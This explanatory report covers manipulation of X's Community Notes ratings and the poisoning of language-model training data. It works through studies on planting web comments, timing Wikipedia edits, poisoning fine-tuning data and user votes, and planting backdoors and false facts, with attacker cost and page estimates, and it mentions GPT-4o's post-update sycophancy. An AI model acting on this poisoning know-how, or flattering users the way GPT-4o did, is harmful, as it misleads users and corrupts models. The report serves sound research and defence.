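Here c_m is the cost of training the prediction model, which is close to zero. The attack needs n_v votes and n_a accounts for each vote. Each account costs c_a, about $3 a month for a prepaid phone number, and each vote costs c_v, about 5 cents of someone's time. Ten votes from ten accounts therefore cost $30 + $0.50 = $30.50.

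This estimate is too low for a first attack because it leaves out the ratings that build each account's history. At 100 ratings per account, these would add $50 at the same wage. X also requires accounts to be at least six months old before they can rate. But the attacker could reuse the same accounts on many notes, and automation would make the votes almost free. A small campaign group could afford even several times the estimate, so the practical barrier has to come from X's other checks.

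### What X adds to the formula

*Gaming Consensus* tests the central formula without the safeguards that X has built around it. X looks for groups of accounts that rate the same notes in unusually similar ways, and can discard their ratings. It also recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. Both safeguards become more effective when an attacker reuses accounts. X also requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of the scale, but this hardly hinders an attacker who already has accounts on both sides.

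Because of the study, X added another check. X asks some contributors to rate particular notes, through notifications and a feed of notes that need help. The software now calculates a second score from these requested ratings alone and withholds the note if this score differs too much from the first. An attacker cannot easily choose which notes X will ask their accounts to rate. If X asked a random 1% of eligible accounts, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts to get the same number of votes into the sample. The $30.50 attack would then cost about $3,000.

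Selvam and colleagues support the new check with this calculation but do not report how many attacks it has stopped. The paper discloses that four of its seven authors worked on Community Notes at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and that the lead author had been an intern on the team. These ties help explain how the fix reached the live system before publication, but they also give the authors an interest in showing that it works. Outsiders can check the main results for X, but they cannot repeat the test on Meta's programme, which uses a similar formula, because there is no comparable public data.

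### When many raters are dishonest

*Gaming Consensus* examines how few ratings can change one note, while Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, study how many dishonest raters it takes to ruin the whole system. They used simulated data because nobody knows the true quality of real notes or the motives of real raters. Each dataset had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.8 million ratings, with activity spread as unevenly as on X. They gave every note a true helpfulness and every rater a true bias, generated ratings from these values, and ran X's published algorithm on those ratings.

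Even when every rater was honest, the algorithm withheld 30% to 40% of the helpful notes if ratings were realistically sparse, and more if raters differed widely in generosity or mostly rated notes from their own side. In a small test where all 2,000 raters rated all 2,000 notes, it withheld only 1.3% of the helpful ones.

The researchers then added bad raters, who rated unhelpful notes normally but tended to vote against helpful ones. When these made up about 12% of all raters, the system published only unhelpful notes, even though the bad raters did not coordinate. When bad raters instead targeted helpful notes with one leaning, they had to make up about 20% of all raters to suppress all such notes, and notes with the opposite leaning were almost unaffected. Under some combinations of polarisation and selective rating among the honest raters, 5% was enough to suppress nine in ten of the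 targeted notes.

The collapse is sudden because of how the algorithm filters out unreliable raters. It removes raters if fewer than two-thirds of their ratings match the eventual decisions. When there are few bad raters, their ratings often differ from the decisions, so the filter removes most of them. Once there are enough bad raters to change the decisions, their ratings start to match and the filter no longer removes them.

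The 12% figure needs some caution because it comes from only one simulated dataset for each combination of settings, and the bad raters always knew which notes were truly helpful. When bad raters acted on only about 70% of their opportunities, they had to make up more than 20% of raters to cause the same breakdown. The simulation also leaves out X's later safeguards against coordinated rating. In June 2025, X's data contained about 1.15 million raters, so 12% would be roughly 138,000 people or accounts.

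Large networks of fake accounts exist. Agents of Influence's 2026 newsletter article *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* reports that X announced it had found a suspected Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts. Nothing in the announcement suggests that these accounts rated notes, which would have required verified phone numbers. A complete breakdown therefore seems unlikely, but suppressing selected notes takes far fewer accounts.

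Goyal and colleagues propose a change to the formula that would weaken such attacks. Currently, every rater has equal influence on i_n once the model has allowed for viewpoint. Their version multiplies i_n by a number for each rater that reflects how closely the rater's past ratings matched the model's estimates of note quality. They tested it on 45 million real ratings from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. In each test, 100 groups of 10 to 80 established raters voted down well-rated notes from the other side. The targeted scores moved 8% to 39% less than under the existing formula. Much of the damage remained, partly because the attackers had earned good records before they began.

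### Attempts on the live system

Some people try to vote notes down together. One Telegram channel posted a false claim about Jacqueline Kennedy on X and asked its followers to reject the note correcting it. According to Columbia Journalism Review, the note gained "helpful" status about three hours after the post appeared and lost it roughly 24 hours later. The reporters found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and one other. The timing is consistent with a successful attack but does not prove one, because a newly published note attracts many more ratings and some notes lose their status through ordinary disagreement.

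Honest partisans can also block an accurate note without any planted accounts. Agents of Influence's *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (2026) describes a false claim that the conservative candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. Official records refuted the claim, and contributors submitted more than 50 notes. None appeared, although they had plenty of ratings. The case resembles the one-sided note in the worked example, where solid opposition from one side keeps i_n at 0.2.

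Before the November 2026 midterm elections, the monitoring company NewsGuard found that 93.1% of the false election claims in its sample carried no Community Note, as reported in The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says*. The figure does not show how many notes were missing because of manipulation. Software now drafts some notes, but this does little for the ones that raters reject. The developer of one such program writes in Agents of Influence's *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that an accurate, neutrally worded note may still fail to win over raters.

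Manipulation of a crowd fact-checking system can be hard to verify, and accusations of it can be just as hard to check. In February 2025 Elon Musk wrote that governments and traditional media were increasingly gaming Community Notes. Engadget's *Elon Musk wants to 'fix' Community Notes on X* (2025) traces his complaint to notes about Ukraine and to a poll showing majority approval for President Zelenskyy, a result Musk did not believe. A disputed note is weak evidence of an attack, since people who merely disagree with Musk could have voted for it.

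Truong and colleagues suggest that a sharp fall in the share of published notes with one leaning is a more useful warning sign. In their simulation, coordinated raters cut that share from about 20% to 1%. To use this signal, X would have to know which way each note leans, but the algorithm's own estimates of that leaning, f_n, become less accurate during an attack. The researchers therefore recommend that someone outside the system check which way notes lean.

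## How planted text gets into a language model's training data

A rating on Community Notes becomes training data as soon as a contributor submits it. Text on a web page is much less likely to be used to train the language model behind a chatbot, because developers discard most of the pages they collect. An attacker who wants to poison pretraining has to either pick a source that developers are almost certain to keep or plant text in so many places that some of it is kept.

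### From web page to training text

Suppose a reader posts a false claim about a local candidate in the comments under a Millgate article. Before a model can be trained on the claim, the page has to be saved by a crawler, a program that follows links and stores what it finds. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled pages. Its crawler stores the HTML that Millgate's server sends but does not run the scripts in it, so it captures comments already in the HTML and misses anything a script would load afterwards.

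Extraction software then removes menus and other page elements and keeps the main text. Simple rules reject pages that are very short or repetitive, or that contain too many symbols. A language classifier rejects pages in languages the developer does not want, and a quality classifier scores the rest, often by how closely they resemble Wikipedia or educational writing. Deduplication removes copies. The developer then trains the model on the remaining text, regardless of whether a journalist or a commenter wrote it.

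The Allen Institute for AI documents these steps for its open model in *Olmo 3* (2025). The institute started with 252.6 billion web documents. Of these, 38.7 billion reached deduplication and 9.7 billion, about 4% of the original number, remained afterward. The software kept the most recently crawled version from each cluster of duplicates. A copy of an old article with a new comment could therefore replace the earlier, clean copy in the data.

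### Expired domains and well-timed edits

Two early routes relied on sources that developers were sure to use. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, first looked at image datasets that consist only of captions and web addresses, so each user has to download the pictures from those addresses. When a domain's registration lapses, anyone can buy it and serve different pictures. The researchers calculated that $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of hundreds of millions of captioned images. They bought a few expired domains for each of ten datasets, served no pictures, and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

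The researchers found no sign that anyone had done so. One domain that looked suspicious belonged to a speculator whose server answered every image request with an advertisement. After their warning, the maintainers of six datasets published cryptographic hashes, which let users detect any change to a file.

The second route plants text through Wikipedia, which does not allow crawlers on its live site and publishes regular snapshots instead. Volunteers revert most vandalism quickly, but a snapshot preserves whatever an article contained when it was copied. The software copied articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could insert a falsehood shortly before an article's turn. Carlini and colleagues estimated from 18 months of edit records that such edits could have reached 6.5% of English articles. They made no edits themselves, and they thought an attack on that scale unlikely because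 Wikipedia limits rapid editing and blocks abusive users. They notified Wikipedia and suggested copying articles in random order or holding each snapshot back until moderators had corrected it.

Wikipedia supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the dataset used to train Olmo 3. Nearly all the rest come from the ordinary web, where an attacker can't know which pages a developer will keep.

### Comments on other people's websites

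Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that a comment planted on an ordinary web page ends up in a training dataset. Their method, HALFLIFE, multiplies three probabilities, each of which assumes success at the step before:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(extraction keeps the planted comment) × P(page passes the filters)

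Graf and colleagues found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl. In their own copies of the pages with comments, they replaced real comments with planted questions and answers, about 37 words long on average. The extraction software kept 71.9% of them, and 5.5% of the remaining pages then passed the Dolma 3 filters. Multiplying the three rates (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055) gives about 0.13%. The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, but the three measurements support the lower figure.

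If each page has probability p of reaching the final dataset, an attacker who wants n documents in it has to try n/p pages. For 250 documents and p = 0.0013, that is roughly 190,000 pages. The table shows what happens to these pages at each stage of the pipeline.

| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Pages tried | | 190,000 |
| Page has a comment section | 3.4% | 6,460 |
| Extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% | 4,645 |
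| Page passes the simple rules | 28.8% | 1,338 |
| Page passes the language filter | 40.4% | 540 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 255 |

The target of 250 comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), who found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that this many documents could plant a backdoor in models of very different sizes.

More than 96% of the 190,000 pages have no comment section, so the attacker would post only about 6,500 comments. But finding places to post them could take longer than the estimate implies. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comment software, only 23% had forms that accepted comments without an account. If survival rates were the same on those pages, an attacker who didn't register for accounts would have to look through more than 800,000 pages.

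Graf and colleagues also point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl would be more documents than Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3. An attacker would have to comment on every page that has a comment section to reach that level, so the smaller campaign in the table is the more realistic threat.

Deduplication removed none of the planted comments in the test. It compared whole documents, so the same comment could appear under a thousand different articles without any two of them counting as duplicates. The other filters also scored whole pages, which may explain why the attacker's wording mattered little. When the researchers had GPT-4.1 revise planted comments over several rounds, using feedback from the pipeline, the comments' survival rate did not rise significantly.

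### Why advertisements fail and rewritten claims survive

Advertisers can also put words on thousands of other people's pages without each publisher's approval, so Graf and colleagues tested automated advertising as a second route. It failed because the 330,567 archived pages they examined contained more than a million advertising slots but no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty containers, because the advertising network chooses and loads an advertisement only when a browser runs the page's scripts.

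A crawler that runs scripts would not help the attacker much. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in full, 76% of the slots held an advertisement in a frame loaded from another site, and browsers hide the contents of such frames from the surrounding page. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but only Google's topic suggestions and stray code. The test left out sponsored articles, which a publisher chooses or approves.

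Some developers also use another language model to rewrite web text into cleaner prose. The researchers tested this step by having GPT-4o-mini paraphrase poisoned pages in the style of Wikipedia. Planted strings of random characters, meant to make a model answer with gibberish, survived in 1.2% of documents, a backdoor trigger in 6.7%, and claims that one company or product was better than a rival in 65.3%. Rewriting protects much better against sabotage than against propaganda because a paraphrase changes the wording but is supposed to keep the meaning.

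### Real planted text

Graf and colleagues tested posting only on private copies of WordPress, the most common comment platform, with its default settings, to avoid the risk of harming users of real websites. Their estimate therefore leaves out spam filters and moderators who delete a comment before the crawler arrives, both of which would lower the attacker's chances.

Some planted text has already reached a pretraining dataset. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced the output of tools that opponents of AI scraping use against crawlers. One tool, Poison Fountain, serves fluent text and code with deliberate errors. Another, Nepenthes, traps crawlers in an endless maze of nonsense pages. The researchers found 564 distinct documents from three such sites in Common Crawl's archives for January to June 2026, 495 of them from the Nepenthes maze. They also searched part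 of FineWeb, a public pretraining dataset, and found one page from the maze among more than 443 million documents. FineWeb's language filter had rated that page as English with 98.5% confidence.

One page of nonsense is unlikely to harm a model. Zhang and colleagues ran samples through reconstructions of three published pipelines and found that the number of documents that passed the filters depended heavily on which filters were used.

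| | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes pages (generator trained on web text) | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |

The same poisoned text was about 500 times more likely to survive C4's filters than DCLM's. Survival did not depend on whether the text was true. In a manual check, about 70% of the Poison Fountain texts contained an error such as an invented fact or broken logic, but most of those rejected failed a rule about how many words must contain a letter. Real technical documentation failed that rule even more often. Removing the full stops at the ends of paragraphs in another set of nonsense pages cut their survival under FineWeb's filters from 91.9% to 16.4%.

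These differences make the HALFLIFE result hard to generalise. Its filtering figure of 5.5% comes from one open pipeline, and another developer's could be many times higher or lower. AI companies do not publish what their crawlers fetch or what they store. The estimate of 190,000 pages is good evidence that the attack is feasible against a dataset like Dolma 3, but for a commercial chatbot it could be wrong by a factor of ten or more in either direction.

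### Smaller languages

Ten thousand planted pages would make up 0.0001% of a dataset of ten billion pages, but 0.1% of one with ten million. Graf and colleagues suggest that attackers could therefore more easily saturate the training data in a language with less text. They did not measure this effect, and their pipeline kept only English text. The advantage is probably greatest for claims about real people and events, where planted text competes with honest text on the same subject.

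Carlini and colleagues examined 35 non-English editions of Wikipedia and found 22 of them easier to poison than the English edition. The share of articles that well-timed edits could poison had a median of 8.2% and a maximum of 25.3%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, so it is easier to predict when an article will be copied. Datasets for these languages also tend to rely more on Wikipedia, so each successful edit has a larger effect.

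### Fine-tuning data and user votes

Attackers can plant text more easily in post-training data, because the set of examples is much smaller and developers often take them from public collections or outside suppliers. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) showed early on that about 100 poisoned examples could be enough to poison a model.

In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) showed that ten planted examples among roughly 1,000 could teach a model to mention something the attacker had chosen, such as a particular country, when a user asked for a certain kind of text. They tested 12 open models, and in 11 the attack worked more than 70% of the time under the most effective settings. For poems of medium length, the average success rate across all settings was 38.8%. The planted content appeared in fewer than 0.5% of answers on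 unrelated tasks on average, so a developer who tested the model only on such tasks would probably miss it.

Biased text can get into training data without anyone intending harm. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) imagined a company that trains a model to edit news but collects articles that lean to one side. They mixed a small number of hostile answers about Joe Biden into 5,000 otherwise neutral examples and submitted them to OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI's checks blocked the fine-tuned GPT-4o mini, but the fine-tuned GPT-4o passed them and learned the bias. Millgate could make the same mistake if it trained a model on its own archive.

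Users can also influence post-training by voting on answers. They have less control than someone who supplies a dataset, because the model writes the answers. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) worked around this limit by prompting a small open model to state a falsehood in some of its replies and then upvoting those replies. After training on 2,000 examples, a tenth of them poisoned, the model chose a false statement about an invented animal in up to 65% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 5% before training. In a test with false financial headlines, adding 100 poisoned examples to 10,000 unpoisoned ones raised the rate from 34% to 73%. The number of poisoned votes mattered more than their share.

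The attack on facts was weak on open questions, which are closer to what people ask a chatbot. The model usually went back to what it had learned in pretraining. Even when half of the 10,000 examples were poisoned, it gave the false answer only 16% of the time.

At least one large company has trained on such votes. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why GPT-4o began to flatter its users and endorse their doubts and anger after an update. The update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as a training signal, which OpenAI believed had probably amplified the problem. The company withdrew the update within days. Nobody had attacked the system, and the votes were only one of several signals, but they may have helped change the model for everyone. OpenAI did not describe any screening for coordinated votes. ChatGPT's many users would dilute a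 small group's votes, but Hillel and colleagues' results suggest that dilution protects less than one might expect, at least up to the 10,000 honest examples they tested.

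## What poisoned training changes in a model's answers

Poisoned text can plant a backdoor in a language model, which affects only answers to prompts that contain the attacker's trigger. It can also change what the model tells everyone who asks about a subject. If the model behind Millgate's chatbot had a backdoor, a reader might get nonsense, but only after typing a certain odd string. If the poisoning had changed the model's claims about the mayoral election, anyone who asked about it might read that a candidate had taken bribes. The figure of 250 documents, which Graf and colleagues used as the attacker's target, comes from an experiment on backdoors. Experiments on planting false claims have produced less consistent effects.

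### A backdoor from 250 documents

For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and other institutions trained 72 models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights). The standard amount of training text was 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, so the largest models trained on 260 billion tokens. Some of the smaller models trained on half or twice the standard amount.

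The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each dataset. Each consisted of a snippet of ordinary text followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. After training, they had each model continue ordinary passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, so it is low for predictable prose and high for gibberish.

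An increase in perplexity of more than 50 meant that the text had visibly degraded. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size, and without the trigger the models wrote normally. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard dataset for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack worked about equally well on both models, although the poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller for the largest.

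Other tests showed the same pattern. The researchers took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, but the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had trained on. They also fine-tuned a Llama model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

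### Why the count matters more than the share

The k/N formula for Millgate's comment filter helps explain this. If nobody else uses the trigger, the model learns about it only from the planted documents, even if a billion clean documents are added. Clean text can still weaken the backdoor indirectly, because training on it changes weights that the backdoor depends on.

The formula does not explain why 100 documents were too few. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned examples. This fits their language-switching test, where packing many poisoned examples into the same step made the attack less efficient. Larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples, which may offset the larger amount of clean text they train on.

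In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in fine-tuning experiments that clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. They told one copy of a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy, trained on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the original model wrote for other users to the training data, the trained copy answered 72% of prompts mentioning Michael in German, and none of the others.

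Their explanation is a simple regression in which the tendency to answer in German depends on the task and the trigger:

score = t × (number task present) + g × (Michael present)

Every poisoned example contains both the task, with weight t, and the trigger, with weight g, so the poisoned data only require t + g to be about 1. Regularisation, the penalty on large weights, then favours putting most of that total on t. The clean lists contain the task without Michael's name and show no tendency towards German, so training on them moves t towards 0 and g towards 1. A test prompt such as "Tell me a short story" with Michael's name added contains only the trigger, so its score is g.

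The number of poisoned examples still mattered. In a second experiment, Clarke and colleagues used outdated bird names to make a model write like someone from the 19th century whenever a prompt mentioned Michael. With 600 poisoned examples and 20,000 clean ones, one model wrote this way in 77.3% of answers. With 100 poisoned examples in a dataset of the same total size, the rate was 7.7%. In both experiments, the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones. Unrelated clean data did not produce the effect, so ordinary web text would probably not strengthen a backdoor this way.

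The share does matter to an attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained poisoned and clean models under matching conditions and compared their perplexity on clean text. The relative increase, Δ, roughly followed a power law in the poisoned share, ε:

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

Both C and a changed with the model's size and the length of training. The exponent a should be 2, by a standard argument. At the best weights for clean text, the slope of the loss is zero, so moving the weights by a small distance proportional to ε raises the loss only in proportion to ε². A tenth of the poison would then do a hundredth of the damage. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and most of the paper tries to explain why. Whatever the exponent, damage without a trigger shrinks as the dataset grows if the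 number of poisoned documents stays fixed.

### Whether a backdoor lasts

The 72 models did not go through the post-training that a chatbot gets before the public uses it. The researchers trained the language-switching model on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, which slowly weakened the backdoor at a rate that varied with how they had planted it. They did not test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive realistic post-training. They also say that more complex behaviour may need more poisoned data.

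A backdoor planted only in pretraining can survive post-training on clean data. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found this in agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a user's computer. The backdoor worked more often in larger models.

### Shifting a preference for everyone

Graf and colleagues tested whether the kind of comment they had traced through the data pipeline could change a model's answers without a trigger. They chose three pairs of rival companies: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair they wrote 60 short questions with answers that favoured one company, planted 40 of them repeatedly in the training data, and kept 20 for testing. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on 40 tokens per parameter.

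The score measures how often a model gave a higher probability to the answer favouring the attacker's company than to the same answer with the names swapped. A score of 50% means no preference. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the largest model scored 71.5%, 19.0 points above a clean model of the same size. The difference fell to 2.6 points after both models went through instruction tuning, a form of post-training that used unpoisoned examples of requests and good responses.

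The table gives some of the results, with the number of poisoned tokens calculated from the poison rate and the size of the training run.

| Parameters | Poison rate | Poisoned tokens | Shift before instruction tuning | Shift afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | +9.5 points | +5.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | +11.1 points | +1.5 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | +18.6 points | +7.4 points |
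| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | +17.6 points | +2.7 points |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | +11.2 points | +2.3 points |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 52 million | +19.0 points | +2.6 points |

Before instruction tuning, the amount of poison predicts the shift much better than its share of the training data does. About 270,000 poisoned tokens shifted the 65-million and 709-million models by similar amounts, although the share was ten times lower in the larger one. A possible reason, based on the k/N formula, is that few web pages directly answer whether Citroën is better than Renault on rough roads, so the planted answers had little competition, much as a rare trigger has none.

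Instruction tuning removed more of the effect in larger models. At the highest poison rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift and the largest about 14%. The backdoor in agents showed the opposite trend with size. One plausible reason is that post-training includes many ordinary questions, which can change how a model answers other ordinary questions, but seldom includes an attacker's trigger.

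The format of the poison also mattered after instruction tuning. The results in the table come from text laid out as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which a developer could easily filter out. When the researchers removed all the speaker labels, so that the text looked more like a normal comment, the largest model still shifted by 18.2 points before instruction tuning. After tuning, its score was 0.3 points below the clean model's.

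These scores compare the probabilities of two prepared answers, and a model that slightly favours one may write neither. The models were tiny by current standards. If the effect kept shrinking as models grew, it would be very small in a commercial chatbot, but an attacker could use more varied text than 40 short answers per pair of companies.

### Replacing a known fact

A campaign against a well-documented fact has to compete with accurate text about it. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) studied this in continued pretraining, where a developer updates an existing model by training it on newer text. They paired 52 well-known facts with plausible falsehoods, such as that Marseille is the capital of France, and wrote each version in styles including news reports, encyclopedia entries and forum posts. They then trained four models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and varied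 the share of texts that gave the false version.

| Share of texts with the false version | Answers that gave the false version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90–100% | more than 55% |

The paper's abstract gives the 55% figure for poison rates of 50% and above, but the detailed results show it only at 90% and above. The share of poisoned texts clearly matters here, because training on true and false texts about the same fact shifts the model's weights in opposite directions. At every poison rate, roughly a quarter to a third of the answers matched neither the true nor the false version, so the false answers mainly replaced correct ones.

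Individual facts tended to flip suddenly after changing little for a long time. When asked questions in Russian, which the training text did not use, the poisoned models gave unclear answers more often than the planted falsehood. They mostly scored about the same as before on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but did much worse on a test of everyday common sense. A developer who checked only the TruthfulQA score could miss dozens of false facts.

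The training data contained only the 52 facts, whereas a real update would consist mostly of text on other subjects. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when false text dominates a model's recent training data on a subject, and an attacker would first have to make it dominant. Churina and colleagues also began with models that had already learned the correct answers, which a false claim about a new event would not have to overcome.

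### Medical misinformation at a low rate

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a much lower poisoning rate. They simulated an attack on The Pile, a public training dataset, by replacing some of its text with medical misinformation. According to TechSpot, they chose 60 topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. These topics appeared more than 14 million times in the dataset, in about 4.5% of its documents.

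In one test, false claims about vaccines replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%. The 2,000 articles containing them cost $5 to generate. Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation* quotes a passage from the study reporting that harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8%. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the usual medical tests. Checking answers against a database of known medical relationships caught 91.9% of the harmful content.

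The headline of Tangermann's article greatly overstates a rise of 4.8% by calling the whole model compromised. In a summary for physicians, Carew reports a probability of 0.038 that so large a difference would arise by chance, just under the usual limit of 0.05, and notes that the researchers used only one dataset. The result is still a warning for publishers, because routine testing would not reveal the small increase in errors, and a popular chatbot that used the model could spread those errors to many readers.

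### From the answer to the decision

People also use chatbots to write briefings and help with decisions, and a planted falsehood may affect these uses differently from direct answers. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) gave eight models further training on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each country. As a control, they trained copies of the models on the same number of true statements. In direct tests, the poisoned models gave the false capital a higher probability than the true one in 95.8% to 100% of cases.

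The researchers then had each model answer questions in a guessing game. The game showed eight cities, and a fixed rule picked a country's capital from the model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France was one of four cities. The rule picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often with the poisoned models than with the controls. The game's design partly explains why the increase was so small, since the rule can correct one wrong answer out of seven. The false capital was also picked more often when the researchers removed this error correction.

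Poisoning also caused errors besides the planted falsehood. With Google's Gemma-2-9B, the rule picked the correct city in 61.7% of games, compared with 88.1% in the control. The false capital accounted for only 10.3 points of this 26.4-point loss, so checking only for the planted falsehood would have missed most of the harm. Most of the remaining loss came from games in which the rule combined inconsistent answers and picked an unrelated city.

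Poisoning could also affect a model that still answered correctly. In a test with 500 false statements per country, the smallest model still gave the true capital a higher probability than the false one in 15 of 33 cases. Yet those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which poisoning changed a correct pick to the false capital. In comparable cases, two clean models differed this way in only three games on average. In the 15 cases, training had greatly narrowed the gap between the two capitals' probabilities without reversing their order.

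Retraining on the truth did not always repair the decisions. In one experiment, poisoned models retrained on true statements went back to favouring the correct capital at least 96.4% of the time. In the game, however, the rule picked it in only 10.8% of cases, slightly worse than guessing among eight cards. Clean models with the same extra training reached 88.4%. When the original poisoning had added false statements beside the true ones instead of replacing them, accuracy after correction was 82.7%.

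### The bushfire story

Tian and Rizoiu used real Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts falsely claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson in New South Wales. Police had taken legal action against 183 people over various fire offences, and had charged 24 of them over fires they had allegedly lit on purpose. The researchers trained copies of a Qwen model on the false posts, corrected versions or neutral text, then asked each copy for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires.

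Of 36 answers from the models trained on false posts, 15 asserted that people had been arrested for arson, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral training and 3 of 36 after training on the corrected posts. Ten of the twelve prompts did not mention arson, and 13 of the 15 assertions came in response to those ten. Among the models trained on false posts, the number of assertions ranged from 2 to 8 of 12 answers per training run.

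Only seven of the 15 assertions included the number 183, while others gave figures such as 13 or 133, so a fact-checker who searched a model's answers for 183 would miss many versions of the arson story. To find out which part of the posts caused the false assertion, the researchers varied the number and the wording separately. Models trained on posts that gave the correct number, 24, but said "arrests for arson" made the false assertion in 58.3% of answers. They never made it when the posts gave 183 but described the charges correctly.

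The false posts made up 1.76% of the tokens in this training, more than a thousand times the share in the vaccine test. The case shows which parts of a story a model can pick up and repeat, but not how many posts that would take in pretraining.

### What 250 documents imply for propaganda

The backdoor experiment is evidence that a huge dataset does not protect a model by diluting whatever an attacker plants. The results on rival companies suggest that dilution may also be a weak defence against claims that few other pages address. A propagandist would therefore have a better chance of changing a model's answers about an obscure official or a recent rumour than about a well-documented fact such as the capital of France.

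However, the 250 poisoned documents in that experiment planted a gibberish backdoor, so 250 is not the number of articles needed to make a chatbot repeat a lie. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while a 37-word comment has about 50, and 250 such comments would contain only 3% as much poisoned text. The experiments do not show whether so little text could plant even the gibberish backdoor, so Graf and colleagues' estimate of 190,000 pages is optimistic for an attacker who relies on short comments.

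Changing a preference would take far more poisoned text. The 520,000 poisoned tokens that moved the 1.3-billion-parameter model by 11.2 points would fill about 10,000 such comments. After instruction tuning, the gain was 2.3 points. Any given page has a 0.13% chance of reaching the dataset, so an attacker would have to try about 8 million pages and post roughly 270,000 comments. An attacker who published longer articles on their own websites would need fewer successful placements, if developers' filters kept the articles.

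The backdoor result applies more directly to censorship than to persuasion. An attacker could try to use the name of a small opposition group or a leaked document as the trigger, so that a chatbot produced nonsense whenever someone asked about that group or document. The experiment with 72 models did not test a trigger of this kind. A real name also appears in unpoisoned pages, each of which would make the attack harder.

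## Propaganda networks and chatbots: training data or search results

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. It is the best-known suspected attempt to poison commercial chatbots, but most of the published evidence concerns pages that chatbots found by searching the web, rather than their training data.

### A network with few readers

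The network launched in April 2022, according to United24 Media. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that about 40 of its sites are in Russian and have domain names that refer to regions of Ukraine. The sites copy almost everything from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. NewsGuard counted 3.6 million articles in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, put the figure at about 6,000 a day. By May 2025 the daily number had risen to as many as 23,000, according to Pulse-Z.

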